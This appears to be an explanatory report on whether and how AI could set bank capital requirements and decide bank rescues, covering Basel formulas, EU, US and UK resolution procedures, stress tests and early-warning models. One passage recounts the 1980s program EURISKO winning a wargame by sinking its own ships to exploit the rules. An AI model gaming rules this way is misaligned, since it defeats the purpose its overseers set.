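# Human oversight of AI-driven bank capital and bank-rescue decisions

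## Bank capital, bank failure and who decides today

Public authorities decide how much capital a bank must hold, and when a bank fails they decide whether to rescue it or wind it down. Artificial intelligence (AI) could supply evidence for these decisions, recommend an answer or, in principle, make the decisions itself. The role that regulators, banks and the public would accept for AI depends first on what the decisions involve and who makes them now.

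Supervisors set capital requirements for every bank, year after year, largely from figures the banks report. Authorities rarely have to choose between rescuing a bank and winding it down, but when they do, they have only days or hours, and their choice determines who loses money. Economists call work on the soundness of single firms microprudential, and work on the stability of the whole financial system macroprudential. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) class much of the capital rulebook as microprudential and crisis management as macroprudential, and they think AI will struggle most with macroprudential work.

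### What capital does

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Its capital is the part of its funding that it never has to pay back, chiefly what shareholders put in and the profits the bank has kept. Capital is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes, not a pile of cash. When borrowers default, the bank's assets shrink but its debts stay the same, so its capital falls by the full amount of the loss.

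This example uses an invented bank, with amounts in billions of euros. Each asset is multiplied by a weight for its riskiness, and the total is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio is common equity, the highest-quality capital, divided by that total. The weights here are round numbers; real ones come from rulebooks and, at many large banks, from the banks' own models.

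| | Before the loss | After a loss of 2 on business loans |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds (weight 0%) | 20 | 20 |
| Mortgages (weight 50%) | 40 | 40 |
| Business loans (weight 100%) | 40 | 38 |
| **Total assets** | **100** | **98** |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 |
| Bonds the bank has issued | 14 | 14 |
| Common equity | 6 | 4 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 60 | 58 |
| **CET1 ratio** | **10.0%** | **6.9%** |

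A loss of 2 percent of the bank's assets has consumed a third of its equity.

The capital requirement has several layers. The first is a minimum for all banks. Under the international Basel standards, which lawmakers turn into binding rules, common equity must be at least 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. The supervisor then adds an amount for the individual bank to cover risks that the common formula misses, such as a large exposure to interest rates or weak internal controls. Buffers are added on top of these two layers. A bank may run down its buffers in bad times, but it then faces limits on dividends and bonuses. One buffer applies to every bank, another rises and falls with the credit cycle, and the biggest banks carry an extra one because their failure would do more damage.

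Suppose the supervisor adds 1.5 percent for the bank in the table and its buffers come to 3 percent, so that it needs 9 percent in all. Before the loss, it was one percentage point above that. Afterwards it still meets the 6 percent made up of the minimum and the supervisor's addition, but it has lost more than two thirds of its buffers. Shareholders could restore the 9 percent with about €1.2 billion of new money. The bank could also shrink. At 9 percent, its €4 billion of equity supports only €44.4 billion of risk-weighted assets, so it would have to shed about €13.6 billion of business loans, more than a third of those it holds. That may be prudent for one bank, but if all banks do it in the same recession, sound firms lose their credit and the losses grow, which is a simple case of systemic risk.

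The layers call for different amounts of judgement. Once the weights are fixed, checking the common minimum takes only arithmetic. The bank-specific addition depends on a supervisor's opinion of one bank and its managers, and the cyclical buffer depends on an opinion about where the economy is going. "Letting AI set capital" could therefore mean anything from speeding up the arithmetic to replacing those opinions.

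### What happens when a bank fails

Supervisors can act before a weak bank fails, for instance by removing its managers. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/808* (2026), lawmakers acknowledge that supervisors have seldom used these early-intervention powers, partly because the triggers were unclear. To address this, the regulation has the European Central Bank (ECB) consider qualitative signs as well as capital, liquidity and bad loans. Most of the regulation applies only from 11 May 2028, as Lovegrove, Born and Vester report in *CMDI legislation published in the OJ* (2026).

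Under current European Union law, a bank counts as failing or likely to fail if its assets are worth less than its liabilities, if it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or if it breaches the conditions of its licence badly enough to lose it. Objective evidence that any of these will happen in the near future is also enough, so the decision can rest on a forecast. A bank that needs extraordinary public support also counts, with narrow exceptions for temporary help to solvent banks.

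If the example bank loses another €5 billion on its business loans, its assets are worth €93 billion and its debts are still €94 billion, so its equity is minus €1 billion. Several things can happen next.

In ordinary insolvency, a liquidator sells the assets and pays the creditors in order of rank. A hasty sale might bring in 85. If depositors rank first, they recover their 80, and the bondholders get the remaining 5 of the 14 they are owed. Meanwhile, the bank's customers may be unable to use their accounts or make payments, and other banks' customers may start to worry.

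Resolution is meant to avoid that interruption. An authority takes control of the bank and can sell it, move its business to a temporary "bridge" bank, split off its bad assets or bail in its creditors. In a bail-in, the old shareholders lose everything first. The authority then writes off €1 billion of the bonds to cover the remaining losses and converts about €4.8 billion more into new shares. With risk-weighted assets now at €53 billion, that restores a CET1 ratio of 9 percent. The bondholders keep €8.2 billion of bonds and own the bank, and the depositors lose nothing. A bail-in works only if the bank has enough suitable debt outstanding, so EU authorities also set a minimum for capital and such debt combined, known as MREL.

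European Union law adds the safeguard that no creditor may lose more in resolution than in ordinary insolvency. Someone therefore has to estimate the result of a liquidation that never took place. The 85 in the example is such an estimate, and a creditor who thinks the true figure was 95 could dispute it.

A government rescue could bring the same bank to the same 9 percent, but taxpayers would provide the €5.8 billion that the bail-in took from bondholders. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, says the UK government injected £137 billion of public money in the global financial crisis because there was no credible resolution regime. Such regimes now exist, but according to the preamble to the European Union's 2026 regulation, authorities seldom use them, and the failures of smaller and medium-sized banks still often cost taxpayers money.

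Real cases can mix these routes. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, US authorities closed both and protected depositors above the $250,000 insurance limit, but not shareholders or managers. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the cost of protecting those depositors at $16.7 billion and sets out both sides of the argument about it. The guarantee may have stopped a run on other banks. It may also have been premature, since two mid-sized banks posed little danger in isolation and the others might have coped. It also gave large depositors everywhere less reason to worry about where they keep their money, a problem economists call moral hazard. The dispute is hard to settle with data because nobody can observe what would have happened without the guarantee.

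### Who has to agree

**The euro area.** *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014* (2014) divides decisions about failing large banks and cross-border groups among several institutions. The ECB, which supervises the largest banks, assesses whether a bank is failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, may make that assessment itself only if it has told the ECB and the ECB has not acted within three days. The Board must also find that no private solution or supervisory measure would prevent the failure in reasonable time and that resolution is in the public interest. If all three conditions hold, it adopts a resolution scheme.

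Under the current European Union text, the Commission then has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to its discretionary parts. During the first 12 hours, it may also ask the Council, made up of member states' ministers, to reject the scheme as not in the public interest or to rule on a material change in the use of the industry-financed resolution fund. The Council acts only on such a proposal and decides by simple majority. If it finds that the scheme is not in the public interest, the bank is wound down under national law. The Commission must also approve any aid from the state or the fund.

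The public-interest test involves five objectives: keeping critical functions running, avoiding harm to financial stability, protecting public funds, protecting covered depositors and investors, and protecting clients' assets. The regulation gives them equal significance and leaves the institutions to balance them case by case. It doesn't provide weights that could be used to automate the choice.

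In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, takes a failed bank into receivership and normally has to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least. The U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* requires the FDIC to compare the alternatives at present value and document its assumptions about interest rates, recovery rates on assets and holding costs. A model could do much of this work.

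The exception allows the FDIC to protect creditors beyond the least-cost limit, but at least two-thirds of its board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must first recommend this in writing. The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President, must then determine that the least-cost route would have serious adverse effects on the economy or financial stability, and that using the exception would avoid or reduce them. Banks repay any loss through a special levy. The Secretary documents the decision and notifies Congress within three days, and Congress's audit office reviews it, including its likely effect on the conduct of banks and uninsured depositors. Since 2010 the exception has covered only banks already in receivership. A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, requires the same two-thirds votes before the boards can recommend receivership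 for other kinds of financial company.

Officials have invoked the bank exception six times, five of them in 2008 and 2009. One of those cases was Wachovia, then the fourth-largest US bank. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDIC first accepted an offer from Citigroup that would have required the agency to partially guarantee $312 billion of assets, then dropped it for an offer from Wells Fargo that needed no FDIC help. Any ranking of the options, whether by a person or a machine, would have been out of date once the new bid arrived.

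**The United Kingdom.** The Prudential Regulation Authority, the supervisory arm of the Bank of England, judges whether a bank is failing or likely to fail. The Bank of England, as resolution authority, then decides whether anything other than resolution is likely to save the bank and whether resolution is in the public interest. HM Treasury's *Banking Act 2009 Special Resolution Regime Code of Practice* (2025) lists seven objectives, again without ranking them. Under the code, the authorities must consider these objectives when they decide what to do about a failing bank, but need not do so when they decide whether it is failing.

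The Chancellor and the Treasury alone decide when public funds are at risk, whatever the amount, a principle that HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding on financial crisis management* (2025) describes as "absolute". If no public funds are at risk and no emergency lending is needed, the Bank of England acts on its own authority and keeps the Treasury informed. The Treasury can also take a bank into temporary public ownership. In a serious threat to stability, it can direct the Bank of England to use a particular resolution tool, but it cannot direct supervisory decisions.

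In all three places, more people must agree as the money involved and the danger to the financial system grow. One reason, according to Danielsson and Uthemann, is that a severe crisis may require changing the law or moving large resources from one group to another, and only political leaders have the legitimacy to do that, however good the predictions are.

### What "AI-determined" can mean

In the speech *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* (2024), Michael Hsu, then acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, described three phases that electronic trading had passed through and AI seemed to be passing through. The computer first supplies inputs, then works as a co-pilot, then acts as an agent. Hsu argued that the harm from weak controls rises steeply with each phase, so a firm should stop before each one and check that controls and accountability are in place. He was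 speaking of banks. For public authorities, the last phase needs dividing, because an agent that an official can stop in time differs greatly from one that nobody watches.

| Step | Setting a bank's capital | Handling a failing bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI supplies data | It estimates future loan losses, and supervisors weigh the estimate with other evidence | It estimates the chance of failure within a year |
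| 2. AI recommends | It proposes an addition of 1.5 percent, and a supervisor must approve it | It proposes a sale instead of a bail-in, and the board votes |
| 3. AI decides unless a person objects | The addition takes effect in ten days unless a supervisor stops it | The scheme takes effect in 24 hours unless an official vetoes it |
| 4. AI decides, with later review | The addition binds at once, and a panel checks it afterwards | The sale goes through at once, and a panel examines it afterwards |
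| 5. AI decides alone | No official reviews the figure | No official reviews the outcome |

At the first two steps, a human is in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each decision. At step three, the human is on the loop and can watch the process and stop it. The time limit at that step has a precedent in the euro area's 24-hour window for objections, though there people draw up the scheme as well as review it. Step four suits capital decisions better than rescue decisions, because a supervisor can lower an excessive capital requirement the next quarter, but the sale of a bank over a weekend is hard to reverse.

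An authority may also move up the scale without choosing to. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that officials who repeatedly see good advice will stop questioning it, until a system formally at step two is in effect making the decisions. They base this on the history of other technologies and do not measure it among bank supervisors. Their argument is still reason enough to check how often officials depart from the advice, as well as who signs the decisions.

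This scale excludes ordinary formulas and fixed triggers. A rule that limits dividends once the CET1 ratio drops below 9 percent also applies without a new decision, but people chose the threshold, published it and can defend it, and the bank can check the result itself. A system that learns derives its rule from data. Nobody wrote that rule down, retraining can change it, and the system's operators may be unable to explain a particular result.

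A single decision can combine a learning system with a fixed trigger. If the system estimates the risk weights and the trigger acts on the resulting capital ratio, the trigger is no longer a plain formula. If no official can set the estimate aside before the dividend limit takes effect, AI has in practice made the decision, even though the only rule in the statute is a number that people chose.

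## How models already set capital requirements, and what AI would change

For almost twenty years, large banks have used statistical models to estimate how risky their own loans are, and those estimates feed directly into their capital requirements. In the United States, the Federal Reserve also runs its own models to project how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. Neither practice depends on modern AI, but both offer evidence of what happens when an estimate replaces a fixed number in the rules.

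### The internal-ratings formula

Under the standards that BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, publishes for the Basel Committee of bank supervisors, a bank can calculate the capital it needs against its loans in two ways. The standardised approach assigns a set risk weight to each kind of loan. The internal ratings-based approach allows a bank to use its own estimates, once its supervisor has approved them. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the formula for this approach. It takes four inputs for each loan:

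- **Probability of default (PD):** the share of similar borrowers that default in a year, on average, under normal business conditions.
- **Loss given default (LGD):** the share of the money owed that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, after it has sold any collateral. The figure has to reflect a downturn, when collateral fetches less.
- **Exposure at default:** the amount the borrower will owe at that point, including credit it has yet to draw.
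- **Maturity (M):** the remaining life of the loan in years.

Every bank on the internal-ratings approach estimates the probability of default. Banks using the "advanced" version also estimate loss given default and exposure, which supervisors supply in the simpler "foundation" version.

The capital requirement K, as a share of the exposure, is then

$$K = \left[ LGD \cdot N\left( \frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R}\; G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}} \right) - PD \cdot LGD \right] \cdot \frac{1 + (M-2.5)\,b}{1 - 1.5\,b}$$

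N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse. In the formula, a borrower defaults when its assets are worth less than its debts. G(PD) converts the default probability into the point on the bell curve below which the borrower's assets must fall for it to default. The value of those assets depends partly on the borrower's own luck and partly on the state of the economy, and the correlation R measures how strongly the economy matters. G(0.999) represents an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse.

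The whole N term is therefore the default rate among such borrowers in that terrible year. Multiplying it by loss given default (LGD) gives the loss. The formula then subtracts PD times LGD, the loss the bank should expect in an average year and already cover with provisions and interest income. The last factor equals 1 for a one-year loan and raises the requirement for longer loans. It depends on b, which equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 ln PD)².

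For loans to large companies, R lies between 12 and 24 percent and falls as the default probability rises:

$$R = 0.12\,w + 0.24\,(1-w), \qquad w = \frac{1-e^{-50\,PD}}{1-e^{-50}}$$

The table follows a one-year loan to a large company, with loss given default at 45 percent, for two estimates of the default probability.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
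| Loss in that year | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Minus the expected loss | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| **Capital requirement K** | **5.86%** | **4.17%** |
| Risk weight (K × 12.5) | 73.3% | 52.2% |

On a loan of €1 million, halving the estimate reduces the requirement by 29 percent, from about €58,600 to €41,700. The multiplier of 12.5 is 1 divided by 8 percent, Basel's minimum for total capital, which includes some long-term debt as well as equity. The risk weight is then used to calculate the CET1 ratio, so a bank that needs a ratio of 9 percent must hold €66,000 of common equity against this loan at the higher estimate and €47,000 at the lower one.

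The formula depends on several large choices that people made. The 99.9 percent confidence level reflects how often supervisors will accept losses that exceed a bank's capital, and the committee set it high partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates. If the committee had chosen 99.5 percent, which allows losses to exceed capital in one year out of two hundred, the requirement in the left-hand column would be 3.7 percent instead of 5.9. That difference is bigger than the one between the two default probabilities.

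The correlations are also choices. The committee estimated those for companies from supervisors' data. For household loans, it worked backwards from large banks' own capital figures and historical losses. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, a later version of the rules, multiplies the correlation by 1.25 for loans to large financial institutions, so banks must hold more capital against those loans.

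The committee also decided that the capital for a loan should not depend on what else the bank owns, because it thought anything more elaborate would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. A bank that lends only to hotels therefore gets the same result for a given loan as a bank that lends to forty industries. The committee calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks and left the others to supervisory review, where supervisors set the bank-specific addition. A good part of the judgement in that addition therefore concerns how concentrated a bank's lending is, which the formula deliberately omits.

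### What banks did with their estimates

A bank that reports a lower default probability needs less capital. Germany's introduction of the formula in 2007 let economists test whether banks responded to that incentive. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) used loan-level records from the Bundesbank, the German central bank. Supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, often after waiting for more data, so for a while a bank's own estimates determined capital for some of its portfolios but not others.

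Behn and colleagues compared banks' estimates of the chance that the same firm would default within a year. Some of the loans were in approved portfolios, where a lower estimate reduced the capital the bank had to hold, and others were in portfolios still awaiting approval, where it did not. Estimates for the same firm should be close, but banks reported lower probabilities, and lower risk weights, for the loans in approved portfolios.

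The approved estimates were also 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates, a shortfall at least as large as the gap between the two columns in the table above. It persisted through the downturn and the recovery, to the end of the data in 2012.

Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans for which they reported less risk, so somebody in the bank seems to have known that the risk estimates were too low. If the low estimates had come from an honest modelling error, the error should have misled the banks' loan officers as well.

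Another possible explanation is the order in which banks submitted their portfolios, but they started with those they knew best, which should have made the approved estimates more accurate. Market power is a more plausible explanation, since a bank with little competition in a line of business can charge higher interest whatever the risk. Behn and colleagues tested this using the curvature of the formula.

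The committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) shows that, for company loans with a maturity of 2.5 years, the same cut in default probability lowers the risk weight more when the probability is already low. A cut from 1 to 0.5 percent lowers the risk weight from 92.3 to 69.6 percent, or nearly 23 points, while a cut from 3 to 2.5 percent lowers it by only about 6 points. If banks were understating default probabilities to reduce their capital requirements, the effect should be strongest among loans with low default probabilities, and Behn and colleagues found that it was.

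They also found a wider gap under the advanced approach, where banks estimate loss given default as well. Under the formula, halving this estimate halves the capital requirement. The Basel Committee had considered prescribing a single function for loss given default in a downturn, but decided that banks' methods were still changing too fast.

Supervisors had approved every model in the approved portfolios, so there was a human in the loop for each model, though not for each loan. Their approval didn't prevent the understatement. Many banks ran more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and a supervisor can check that a model is well built without noticing that dozens of defensible modelling choices all push the results in the same direction. Banks that adopted the approach expanded their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that kept the traditional method. The adopters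 were mostly the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage.

The figures come from the 2015 draft and from a single country. In the published article, *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) again conclude that banks systematically underreported risk, and that those with more to gain did so more. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical relationship tends to break down once an authority relies on it for control. A bank's default estimates, for example, may be good until they are used to set its capital requirement. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Goodhart's law as a basic obstacle to controlling finance.

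Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, review the evidence ten years after their draft and favour simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without risk weights. The leverage ratio leaves a bank little room for self-serving estimates, but a bank that faces only this ratio has a reason to swap safe assets for riskier ones. The example bank in the previous section had €6 billion of equity and €100 billion of assets, so its plain equity-to-assets ratio would be 6 percent. If it swapped its €20 billion of cash and government bonds for business loans, that ratio would still be 6 percent, although its CET1 ratio would fall from 10 to 7.5 percent.

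### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee kept the models but limited how much they could reduce capital requirements. Basel II had done this temporarily, requiring banks that moved to the internal-ratings approach to hold at least 95 percent, then 90 and finally 80 percent of an amount based on the 1988 rules. The December 2017 revisions introduced a permanent limit, the output floor. Once fully phased in, it prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standardised approach would give.

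Suppose a bank holds only one-year company loans like the one in the table, and their standardised weight is 100 percent. If the bank reports an honest default probability of 1 percent, its models produce a risk weight of 73.3 percent, just above the 72.5 percent floor. If it reports 0.5 percent instead, the models produce 52.2 percent, but the floor keeps the total at 72.5 percent. The floor therefore limits the reduction in required capital from this understatement to about 1 percent, instead of 29 percent.

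The two approaches treat loss provisions differently, so the UK rules include an adjustment that makes their totals comparable, according to OpenAfterHours' *Basel 3.1 Framework Differences*, a set of unofficial software notes.

The floor will remain useful if banks' models become harder to understand, because it works even when nobody understands them. It would limit the savings by the same amount if a neural network produced the default probabilities. But the floor applies to the bank as a whole, so a bank can still understate the risk of one portfolio as long as its other portfolios keep the total above the floor. And once a bank is at the floor, its requirement no longer reflects its own risk estimates, so it gains nothing from having an accurate model rather than a carelessly built one.

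### When the authority runs the models

In the Federal Reserve's stress test, banks supply the data and the authority does the modelling. Under the rule the Fed adopted in 2020, the test produces a stress capital buffer for each large bank. This replaced the fixed buffer of 2.5 percent for those banks, and the steps are as follows:

1. The Fed writes a scenario for a severe recession, with paths for unemployment, house prices, share prices and other variables.
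2. Its models project each bank's income and losses over nine quarters of that scenario.
3. The projected losses and income give a CET1 ratio for every quarter.
4. The buffer equals the fall from the starting ratio to the lowest projected ratio, plus four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets. It cannot be less than 2.5 percent.

Suppose the example bank were American, with equity of 6 billion dollars and risk-weighted assets of 60 billion. The models project loan losses of 4 billion and other income of 1.9 billion. Ignoring tax, equity falls to 3.9 billion and the CET1 ratio drops from 10 to 6.5 percent. The bank plans dividends of 0.3 billion, or 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. Its stress capital buffer is the 3.5-point drop plus 0.5 for dividends, or 4 percent. Adding the common minimum of 4.5 percent, it needs a CET1 ratio of 8.5 percent.

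If the models had projected losses of $4.6 billion, the bank's capital requirement would be 9.5 percent. It would have to hold about $600 million more equity because the projected losses from a hypothetical recession were 15 percent higher. A bank that can't run the models cannot tell whether the higher figure reflects its loans or a flaw in the calculation.

In December 2024, banking and business groups sued the Federal Reserve over its undisclosed models. They argued that models that determine a binding capital requirement are in effect rules, and that the public should have had the chance to comment on them. In 2025 the Fed proposed disclosing the models and inviting comment.

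Regulators have a good reason to keep the models secret. If banks can run the test themselves, they can buy the assets whose losses the models underestimate. Many banks might buy the same ones, and the test would then miss the risk that threatened most of them at once. The German evidence makes this plausible, since banks there adjusted their estimates to a public formula. But secrecy can also leave errors uncorrected, because outsiders who might have found them can't examine the models.

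The dispute shows that banks distrusted requirements nobody outside the Fed could reproduce even before AI was involved. Fed officials chose the models, ran them and answered for the results, and the banks still went to court. The plaintiffs had a financial interest in lower requirements, so the lawsuit is weak evidence about what a disinterested observer would accept. It does suggest that making an official responsible for an opaque requirement won't stop those subject to it from asking how it was calculated.

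Disclosure would also solve less of the problem for a learning system. Someone who has a conventional model's equations can usually both reproduce a result and follow the reasoning. If an authority published every parameter of a neural network, any bank could reproduce its capital requirement exactly, but it might still not know why the requirement was one percentage point higher than last year.

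### What a learning system would add

The smallest change would keep the Basel formula and use machine learning only to estimate its inputs. A bank would still need its supervisor's approval, and the conditions BIS lists for the internal-ratings approach include the design of the rating system, its governance and the validation of its estimates. These conditions are harder to apply to a model that keeps changing. If a model is retrained every week, the June version may differ considerably from the one the supervisor approved in January. The supervisor can either review each new version, which removes much of the benefit of frequent retraining, or approve the training procedure without examining the models it later produces.

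A more ambitious change would let the authority's own system set the requirement directly. The main attraction is that the system could account for factors the formula ignores. Hertig (2022), in *The Political Economy of AI-Driven Financial Supervision*, expects AI to allow more differentiated outcomes because it can use more variables. The system could distinguish a bank that lends only to hotels from one that lends to forty industries, and estimate how much more capital the first should hold. Supervisors now make that assessment themselves.

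The rest of the bank-specific addition would be harder to hand over to AI. One reason for imposing it is weak internal controls, which a supervisor may learn about from how managers answer questions in a meeting. Hertig raises the possibility that AI-driven supervision concentrates on areas where data exist or risks are easy to measure. If so, a bank could face a very precise capital charge for concentrated lending but no charge for having a chief executive who ignores the risk department.

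Setting a separate capital requirement for each bank also makes favouritism harder to spot than under a common rule, where an exception stands out. When requirements are built from hundreds of variables, an unusually low one may look like good modelling. Hertig warns that abuse of supervisory power becomes harder to detect under these conditions, especially when it favours established banks.

**More frequent updates.** A system that revised requirements every month could respond to a bank's growing risk long before the next annual review. It could also make recessions worse. If a downturn moves the estimated default probability of the loan in the table from 0.5 to 1 percent, the requirement rises by 40 percent, from 4.17 to 5.86 percent of the exposure. A bank with no spare capital would have to cut this kind of lending by 29 percent, when its borrowers most need credit. Economists call such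 a rule procyclical because it amplifies economic swings. The Basel formula dampens the effect by using an average default probability for normal conditions. A learning system rewarded for accurate short-term forecasts would lose that protection unless its designers restored it.

**AI decisions could be harder to explain.** When the formula raises a bank's requirement, the reason can be stated in full, for example that the estimated default probability rose from 0.5 to 1 percent, and anyone can redo the calculation. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that a large neural network's answer may depend on one particular configuration of a trillion parameters. They conclude that an AI that cannot explain its reasoning suits only some applications, and they ask how a bank could challenge a regulator's AI if neither the bank nor the judge can follow its decision.

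Whether or not the law requires reasons, a bank needs to know why its capital requirement was set where it was so that it can respond. The most practical explanation would list the changes to its business that would lower the requirement. But a bank could also use that list to reduce its measured risk without reducing its actual risk.

Banks will have AI too. Writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, Danielsson and Uthemann expect it to be very good at finding transactions that achieve the same economic result with a lower capital charge. Their earlier paper describes EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories, then told its creator that neither he nor the program was welcome. Supervisors can't exclude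 banks like this. Banks may also learn to exploit a rule about rescues.

AI could help supervisors here too. In Germany, the warning signs were already in the data. Two banks gave different default probabilities for the same firm, and interest rates were high on loans with low reported risk. A system that searched for such contradictions every month would flag them for supervisors to investigate, without setting any requirement itself. Banks would adapt to this too, but hiding the contradiction would cost them more, because a bank can change a default estimate for free but loses money on every risky loan it underprices.

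### One engine for every bank

If an authority used one system to set capital for all banks, banks would no longer grade their own loans, which would remove the incentive problem in the German data. But as Danielsson and Uthemann point out, mistakes would become systemic.

Suppose ten banks use ten separate models, each with an independent 10 percent chance of seriously understating risk. On average, one bank will be short of capital, and the chance that five or more are short at the same time is about 0.16 percent. If all ten banks use the same model, with the same 10 percent chance of error, the average is still one bank, but there is a 10 percent chance that all ten are short together. An authority that looked only at average accuracy would see no difference between the two arrangements, although the second is far more likely to end in a crisis.

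Real models are never fully independent, because banks learn from the same recessions and the existing formula already gives them the same correlations and confidence level. If the committee has set the correlation for company loans too low, every bank on the internal-ratings approach holds too little capital against them. With a single engine, the default probabilities and everything else would share the same errors too. When those errors were corrected, all the banks would receive their new requirements on the same day, and those that fell short would start selling assets or cutting credit together.

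The same thing could happen without any official decision. Danielsson and Uthemann expect banks and authorities to buy their analysis from the same few suppliers, so the supervisor might check a bank's figures with an engine that misses the same things as the bank's own. In the 2025 article, they add that using different suppliers may not be enough, because systems that retrain at the same time on similar data can reach the same conclusion almost simultaneously.

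Hertig is less worried than Danielsson and Uthemann. He thinks AI is unlikely to increase systemic risk, though he warns that introducing it too hastily into systemic supervision could deepen a crisis. Neither side has measurements, since no authority has yet used AI to set capital for a whole banking system. Danielsson and Uthemann offer the more specific mechanism, and the reasoning about shared errors holds whether or not the model uses AI.

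Their remedy is for authorities to use different engines from the banks they supervise, to consult several suppliers on important questions, and to require a measure of statistical accuracy with each recommendation. Engines from different suppliers will sometimes disagree about a capital requirement. If one puts the default probability of a large class of loans at 1 percent and another at 0.5 percent, the authority has to choose between a requirement of 5.86 percent and one of 4.17 percent. It could take the average or always use the higher figure, but either rule is a policy about how cautious to be, and someone would have to adopt it before the engines ran.

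## How an algorithm would identify a failing bank and choose between rescue and wind-down

An algorithm that handled failing banks would have to recognise that a bank was heading for failure and then choose a response. Researchers have worked on predicting failure for decades and have thousands of failed banks to learn from. They have done far less quantitative work on choosing a response, and even an accurate prediction that a bank will probably fail does not establish whether public money would save it.

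### How an early-warning model learns

An early-warning model is trained on a table of past records. Each row describes one bank at one date, with columns for measures such as capital, profits and lending growth. The last column is 1 if the bank failed within the following year and 0 if it did not. Training means finding a rule that uses the other columns to make a good guess at the last one.

The traditional rule is logistic regression. It multiplies each figure by a weight, adds the results to get a score, z, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of −4 gives a failure probability of 1.8 percent. If falling profits push the score up to −3, the probability rises to 4.7 percent. Anyone who has the weights can see how much each figure contributed to the score.

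A random forest, a common machine-learning alternative to regression, consists of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether capital is below 6 percent and, if so, whether lending grew by more than 20 percent. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the records and a random choice of columns, so the trees' errors differ. The forest's estimate is the share of trees that predict failure. A forest can detect combinations that a regression misses unless someone adds them by hand, such as fast lending growth being dangerous mainly when capital is low.

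Either kind of model produces a probability, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but also flags more sound banks. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of failures caught against the share of sound banks flagged. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen failing bank a higher score than a randomly chosen surviving one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

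The score is a fair measure of the model only if the test cases were not in its training data. A bank's accounts change little from one quarter to the next, so if the spring figures are in the training data and the summer figures are in the test, the model can do well by recognising the bank. Suss and Treitel (2019), in *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning*, a Bank of England staff paper, kept whole banks and whole quarters out of the training data to avoid this. A stricter test is to train the model only on the years up to a certain date and have it predict the next one, as a supervisor would have had to.

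### What the models have achieved

The largest body of evidence is from the United States. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses balance sheets for about 37,000 US banks between 1863 and 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. It predicts failure using ordinary regression with a handful of inputs. For the years since 1959, these were income relative to assets, reliance on expensive funding such as time deposits and wholesale borrowing, the interaction of the two, the bank's recent growth and age, and economic growth and inflation. The AUC figures below come from tests in which each forecast used only earlier data.

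| Failure within | 1863–1934 | 1959–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 3 years | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 5 years | 0.78 | 0.81 |

In the modern data, income relative to assets, combined only with the bank's age, predicts failure at a one-year horizon with a score of 0.94. This simple measure works because most banks fail slowly. Over the five years before a modern failure, bad loans rise by about 10 percentage points and equity falls by about 8 percent of assets. This decline often follows a lending boom. The published version, *Failing Banks* (2026) in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, again concludes that bank failures are highly predictable from simple public accounting figures.

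This success may be partly due to slow supervisors. A modern US bank usually fails when the authorities close it. Its accounts look worse the longer they wait, and as Correia and colleagues point out, this delay makes failure easier to predict. If supervisors closed weak banks promptly, the same model would probably score lower, although the public would be better off.

In countries where few banks fail, a model needs something other than failure to predict. Even after counting rescues, distressed mergers and emergency share issues, Suss and Treitel found only 21 UK cases since 2001. They instead treated a bank as distressed if supervisors' confidential risk score for it was in the "high" range. Their data covered 170 banks and building societies from 2006 to 2012, with 31 figures for each of 3,181 quarterly records. They compared two kinds of logistic regression with four machine-learning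 methods. The random forest predicted distress a year ahead better than any other single model, and a combination of models did better still.

That result comes from an unusual period in the past. Supervisors had put banks in the high range in 56.7 percent of the records, because the period includes the financial crisis. The most important variable in the forest was average real earnings across the UK. Because that figure is the same for every bank in a given quarter, it can't by itself separate weak banks from strong ones. It can separate bad quarters from good ones, and it may be more useful when combined with a bank's own figures.

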